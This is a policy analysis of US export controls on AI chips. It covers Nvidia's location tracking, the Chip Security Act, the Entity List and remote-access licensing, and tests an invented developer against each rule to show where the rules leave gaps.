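Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software and would keep visiting customers' sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to become official partners.

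Martin notes that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips. This is the closest thing to a large trial so far, but it shows only that the system can run at that scale. A better test would measure how often the software gets a chip's location wrong or fails to detect that someone has moved one. Nvidia has sold millions of data center chips, and a company that intends to smuggle its servers will not keep the software running after they leave the building. A chip that stops reporting is still a useful lead for an inspector, who otherwise has to choose among thousands of sites.

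### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would require the Commerce Secretary, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on the covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic inventories at the buyer's site. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries, or when there was evidence of tampering. Commerce would be allowed,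 but not required, to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip.

Rehman, who has no legal background, makes two criticisms that the quoted text supports. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and stronger ones might now take four years. And "periodic" audits do not have to be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports the second criticism. If Commerce accepted scheduled inventories, the law would require roughly the kind of check that prosecutors say the group in that case had already passed by using dummy servers.

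The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, says that its representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nothing was in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

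Supporters also argue that tracking would allow the US to sell more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that without tracking, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese products, and generous exports, which smugglers exploit. This argument is strongest for countries such as Malaysia, where BIS has just chosen broad restrictions.

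The bill's supporters want to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which the president can hardly refuse to sign. Senate negotiators were already planning this in July (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The last approval needed came on December 3, when Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, accepted three chip bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the committee the same day.

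The text of the defense bill, released on December 8, includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, and the House could vote on the bill within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The final tracking provisions may differ from the committee's version.

Tracking would mainly help against resellers who move chips into China. It would not help with rented chips. All 2,304 chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta could have answered a landmark server in Indonesia on time every day while engineers in Shanghai trained models on them. A chip's reply identifies the chip and limits where it could be, but it doesn't show who has logged in. The defense bill deals with renting separately. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would direct Commerce to require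 licenses for remote access. That would give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis, but operators would still have to find out who their customers are.

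## One AI developer's group put through each rule

An AI developer that uses subsidiaries, resellers and rented chips comes under several rules at once, and each covers only some of its arrangements. Heron Labs, an invented developer, gets computing power in four ways:

- Heron Singapore, a wholly owned subsidiary, is buying 300 H100s for its own server room.
- Johor Compute, a Malaysian joint venture, is buying 800 H100s to rent out to local businesses. Heron Labs owns 45 percent of it. A Malaysian energy company owns the other 55 percent and appoints most of the directors.
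- A reseller in Seoul with no ties to Heron is buying 80 H100s. It will sell them to Heron Labs, which will keep them in Seoul.
- An independent Japanese company in Osaka is about to lease Heron Labs 1,000 H100s that it already owns.

The table tests these arrangements three times. In the first run, Heron Labs is headquartered in Hangzhou, China, and BIS has not listed it. In the second, BIS has listed Heron Labs, but none of its affiliates, for everything subject to the EAR. In the third, Heron Labs is listed in the same way but is headquartered in Istanbul, Turkey, which is not a D:5 country.

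"Yes" means someone needs a license because of that device. The ownership rows show how the Affiliates Rule would apply if it took effect again. While it is suspended, every answer in those rows is no.

| Heron Labs | Device | Singapore subsidiary buys 300 | Johor joint venture buys 800 | Seoul reseller sells 80 to Heron | Osaka company leases out 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, unlisted | Naming | No | No | No | No |
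| China, unlisted | Ownership counting | No | No | No | No |
| China, unlisted | Headquarters test | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| China, unlisted | Remote-access rule | No | No | No | Yes |
| China, listed | Naming | No | No | Yes | No |
| China, listed | Ownership counting | Yes | No, but a red flag | No | No |
| China, listed | Headquarters test | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| China, listed | Remote-access rule | No | No | No | Yes |
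| Turkey, listed | Naming | No | No | Yes | No |
| Turkey, listed | Ownership counting | Yes | No, but a red flag | No | No |
| Turkey, listed | Headquarters test | No | No | No | No |
| Turkey, listed | Remote-access rule | No | No | No | No |

The table leaves out the license that nearly every buyer without an American parent has needed in Singapore and Malaysia since November 19, 2026. The first two purchases need that license in all three runs, whoever owns the buyer, but would not need it if Heron had set up the same two companies in Japan.

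### Headquartered in China and unlisted

Naming and ownership counting have no effect in the first run, because both depend on a listed party and there isn't one. The headquarters test covers Heron Singapore because its parent is in Hangzhou, and it covers the Seoul sale because the purchaser is Heron Labs itself.

The Seoul chips change hands twice. The reseller needs a license for its sale to Heron Labs, which is an in-country transfer. The server maker that supplies the reseller also needs one if the chips are for Heron, but it may know only that its customer is Korean and has a Korean address. The table shows what the law requires, but in this column compliance depends on what the server maker knows.

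The answer for Johor Compute is "probably not" because BIS has never defined "ultimate parent". The natural candidate is the Malaysian energy company, which owns a majority and appoints the board. A private agreement that gave Heron Labs control would change the answer. Chip exporters should discover Heron Labs's stake in any case, since BIS now expects them to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries.

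The joint venture falls outside the remote-access rule only because it rents to local businesses. If Heron Labs rented all 800 chips, it would have about 12.6 million TPP, just above the 12 million threshold, and Johor Compute would need a license. Heron's 45 percent stake would make no difference, because the rule depends on who uses the chips.

The Osaka lease totals 15.8 million TPP. Because the chips are already in the building, the data center company has to apply before the service starts. The headquarters test does not cover the lease because the Japanese company bought the chips for itself and keeps them.

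Heron could cut the lease to 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, and nobody would need a license for it. But the limit also applies across linked data centers. Suppose Heron's engineers ran the 700 chips in Osaka and the 300 in Singapore as one system:

(700 + 300) × 15,800 = 15,800,000 TPP

BIS would presumably count both sites, since both serve a company with a Chinese parent. The Osaka company might never learn of the connection, because Heron's engineers could set it up themselves.

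### The same developer on the Entity List

Listing a Chinese developer adds almost nothing to the controls on its advanced chips. Only the Seoul sale changes in the naming row, and it already needed a license under the headquarters test.

The listing matters for ordinary goods such as network switches, storage and general-purpose processors. Heron Labs could no longer buy American versions of these without a license, and BIS would presume denial. Heron Singapore could still buy them for its own use because it is legally distinct from Heron Labs. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that BIS listed in 2019, relied on the same distinction when it sold shares in Hong Kong in 2021. It said in its prospectus that the listing applied to its Beijing subsidiary and not to the rest of the group.

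BIS handled this problem in 2019 by naming Huawei International in Singapore and Huawei Technologies Japan separately. The Affiliates Rule would cover Heron Singapore without a separate entry, but it would miss Johor Compute, which is five percentage points below the 50 percent threshold. BIS would have to list the joint venture by name to cover it. BIS said in the Federal Register that the End-User Review Committee could still list an affiliate below the threshold if it had specific facts about that company.

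Neither device affects the Osaka lease. An Entity List entry covers sales to a listed end user, but the EAR define an end user as the person abroad that "receives and ultimately uses" the items. Heron Labs would use the Osaka chips without receiving them.

An official could try to argue that Heron was the real recipient if the Japanese company had bought the chips specially for it. BIS's published opinions on cloud computing would weigh against this argument, and the Chinese company iFlytek reportedly rented A100s while it was on the list.

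The lease still needs a license because Heron Labs is Chinese, but the listing does not change the standard of review, which BIS set as case by case for all D:5 customers. BIS would presume denial of a request to sell Heron Labs even a basic American product such as a stapler, but would consider on its merits a request to rent it 1,000 H100s. Officials can take the listing into account and would probably refuse many such applications, but the rule doesn't require them to.

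Zhipu, a Beijing company, is the one good real example of a listed developer of large language models. BIS listed it and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu has since released several more capable models, and it sold shares in Hong Kong a year after BIS listed it. This fits the table, in which a listing does not restrict the most useful source of computing power. It doesn't prove the listing had no effect, since nobody can observe how Zhipu would have done without it.

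### Listed, with headquarters in Istanbul

Moving Heron Labs to Istanbul changes four cells to "no", because the headquarters test and the remote-access rule both depend on a headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The listing still covers the Seoul sale. If the Affiliates Rule returned, its ownership test would cover Heron Singapore.

The Osaka lease does not require a license, and would not even if it were for 100,000 chips. BIS's explanation of the remote-access rule and Morrison Foerster's summary both define the customer only by where it or its parent has its headquarters. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that part of BIS's old position on cloud computing still applies under the rule, and a listed developer in Istanbul falls within that part.

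As the rules stand, then, being on the Entity List does not generally stop a developer outside the D:5 countries from renting computing power. There are three partial exceptions:

- Americans may not knowingly provide services that support certain weapons or foreign military-intelligence work, whoever the customer is.
- If the Treasury also put Heron Labs on its main sanctions list, American cloud companies could not deal with it at all. The Japanese company could continue only if no part of the deal touched the United States, which is difficult when customers pay in dollars.
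- A Chinese company that receives H200s under the January 2026 policy must keep "prohibited part 744 parties", which include listed companies, from using them remotely, according to the Federal Register.

Because of the last exception, Heron Labs could not lawfully get time on those H200s in a Shanghai data center but could rent the same model of chip in Osaka.

The rules on buying chips are nearly as loose while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Suppose Heron had a wholly owned subsidiary in Tokyo that was not itself listed. It would have no Chinese parent, and these chips need no general license for Japan, so it could buy 10,000 H100s and let engineers in Istanbul use them over a network. The seller would have a red flag to resolve, but a truthful statement that the chips would stay in Tokyo might well be enough. If the Affiliates Rule returned, it would stop the purchase but would not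 affect the lease.

Few companies are in this position today, because most of the AI developers on the Entity List are Chinese. One example is NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells software for spying on phones. BIS listed it in November 2021, and Israel is not a D:5 country.

The omission is hard to justify in principle. BIS based the remote-access rule on the harm that advanced models could do, including cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation. A listed company in Istanbul could do the same harm, and the government has already found specific facts that point to a risk in its case. Under the present rule, a cloud provider needs a license to serve a Chinese hospital group with no such record, but not to serve the company in Istanbul. The drafters were probably thinking of China and did not consider listed companies elsewhere. BIS could fix this by adding listed parties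 to the customers the rule covers, and it is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

### What carries over from Huawei

BIS had much the same motive in 2019 and 2026: to stop companies it saw as evading, or likely to evade, an existing restriction. In 2019 it listed Huawei's affiliates to stop Huawei from evading its own listing. In 2026 it announced the remote-access rule as a way to stop companies from evading the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

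Huawei owned its affiliates, whereas the Osaka company's only tie to Heron is a contract. So the closer Huawei precedent for the lease is the August 2020 chip rule, which covered independent suppliers whose products would end up with Huawei. That rule also made a company with no ownership tie to the target responsible for finding out where its product would go.

In 2019, BIS inferred risk from the corporate tie between Huawei and its affiliates. Under the headquarters test, it makes the same inference about Heron Singapore automatically. A lawyer defending the test could fairly say that the government has treated a corporate tie as enough to infer risk since 2019.

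The third similarity is that BIS moved from naming companies to controlling categories. With Huawei, it took 15 months to get from a list of companies to a rule that followed chips through supply chains. With AI, it took seven years to get from listing companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek in 2019 to controlling cloud providers in 2026.

BIS continued to list individual companies. When it announced the headquarters test in October 2023, it listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Foundries needed a license to send chips to those companies or to anyone acting for them. In November 2026, four days after the remote-access rule took effect, BIS listed Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex.

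### Where the comparison breaks down

Huawei shipped about 189 million phones in 2020, and each one needed a processor, so a government that could stop processor deliveries could stop phone production. Heron Labs needs only the trained model from the Osaka chips. Once training ends, it can copy the model to Hangzhou and cancel the lease.

This makes a developer harder to control after the fact, but in one respect easier to control in advance. Huawei stockpiled parts before the September 2020 cutoff and went on selling phones made from them, but a developer can't stockpile computing time. If the Osaka company ended the lease halfway through training, Heron would have an unfinished model and no chips, and have to find another provider at once. A control on renting can therefore take effect much faster than a control on parts, if the government acts before training ends.

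The Huawei listings began with an indictment of one company, while the headquarters test and the remote-access rule involve no accusation. Defenders of the newer rules can point out that most of the 68 affiliates listed in 2019 had not been accused of anything either. But the inference about those affiliates began with an allegation about their parent, whereas Heron's first run involves no allegation.

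The Huawei case is therefore poor support for the headquarters test on grounds of fairness. Controls on whole countries are a better precedent because they do not have to meet the Entity List's standard of evidence.

Splitting is the most practical difference. In 2020 only TSMC and Samsung could make the most advanced phone processors, so a rule that bound two or three foundries was nearly enough. Many companies rent out H100s. A customer stays under the threshold with 759 of them at one provider, so a developer that wanted 10,000 could rent them from 14 unconnected providers:

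10,000 ÷ 759 ≈ 13.2

Each provider could truthfully report that it was under the limit. The developer could not train one large model this way without linking the sites and exceeding the limit, but it could run a finished model, test many small ones or generate training data.

Splitting also gets harder with scale. ByteDance reportedly planned to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. At 300 chips per provider, it would need 120 providers, and an arrangement involving that many companies would be unlikely to stay secret. The threshold works reasonably well against the largest users but badly against a developer of Heron's size, which could avoid it by dividing its 1,000 chips between two providers.

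Nearly all of the 14 providers would also still depend on one supplier, Nvidia, for their chips, and Nvidia is now asking young cloud companies for their customer lists. Its position in 2026 resembles TSMC's in 2020. If the Huawei case has a practical lesson for rented computing power, it is probably that one supplier near the top of the supply chain can find out more than many small ones at the bottom. But that supplier may know only what its customers tell it, as TSMC did with Sophgo.

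### Controlling developers by name or by category

People who want the government to restrict particular developers usually point to what those companies have done. In December 2025, lawmakers including John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of companies it says help the Chinese military. That list does not restrict exports, but the request follows the same reasoning as an Entity List entry, that the government should look at a company's record, publish its conclusion and let everyone else trade. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a related argument when it asked BIS to apply ownership counting only to listed companies with evidence of diversion.

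Much of the argument for listing companies by name rests on objections to broad rules. BIS received 43 comments on its first AI chip controls, and one commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rules. Smaller companies, the commenter said, would either not know whether they were complying or would "over-comply" by giving up lawful sales. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. A list of names lessens both problems, since any clerk can check it and it doesn't affect most customers.

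BIS answered that it had simplified the chip definitions and added red flags to help sellers. It defended its speed by writing that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China substantial time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and to stockpile parts for supercomputers. That argument also counts against naming companies, because those BIS has not yet named have the same opportunity, as Huawei's cloud units did for 15 months.

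The case for broad rules depends on what suppliers can be expected to know. When BIS wrote its foundry rule, it wanted "objective, bright-line rules" that would help chipmakers recognize a risky order. A foundry can measure a die, and a data center company can count the chips it rents to a customer, but neither can judge whether a developer works for an army. A rule that covers a whole category of companies also applies to new ones that have not yet been added to a list.

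Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for putting the duty on cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They thought controlling access to rented computing power could be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time. A provider could cut Heron off, but precise control depends on the provider knowing that its customer is Heron, and a reseller in between can prevent that.

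Industry responds that broad rules aimed at China burden everyone else. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the AI Diffusion Rule was complex and in places impractical. The government dropped that rule the next month. The November 2026 rule is narrower, but a Malaysian bank that wants H100s for its own use now needs a license because other buyers in Malaysia might divert theirs.

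Supporters of broad rules can reply that the bank will probably get its license, while a developer that finishes training keeps its model permanently. That argument is strong for very large clusters but weak for small purchases. The country requirement currently has no threshold, and this difference is a reason to add one there too.

The three runs suggest that the two sides are arguing about different companies. A list alone would miss the unlisted developer in Hangzhou, which is the common case, and the two headquarters rules miss the listed one in Istanbul. A rule that required a license for large rentals to both D:5 and listed companies would cover the Osaka lease in all three runs, though Heron could still avoid the requirement by signing two leases of 500 chips.
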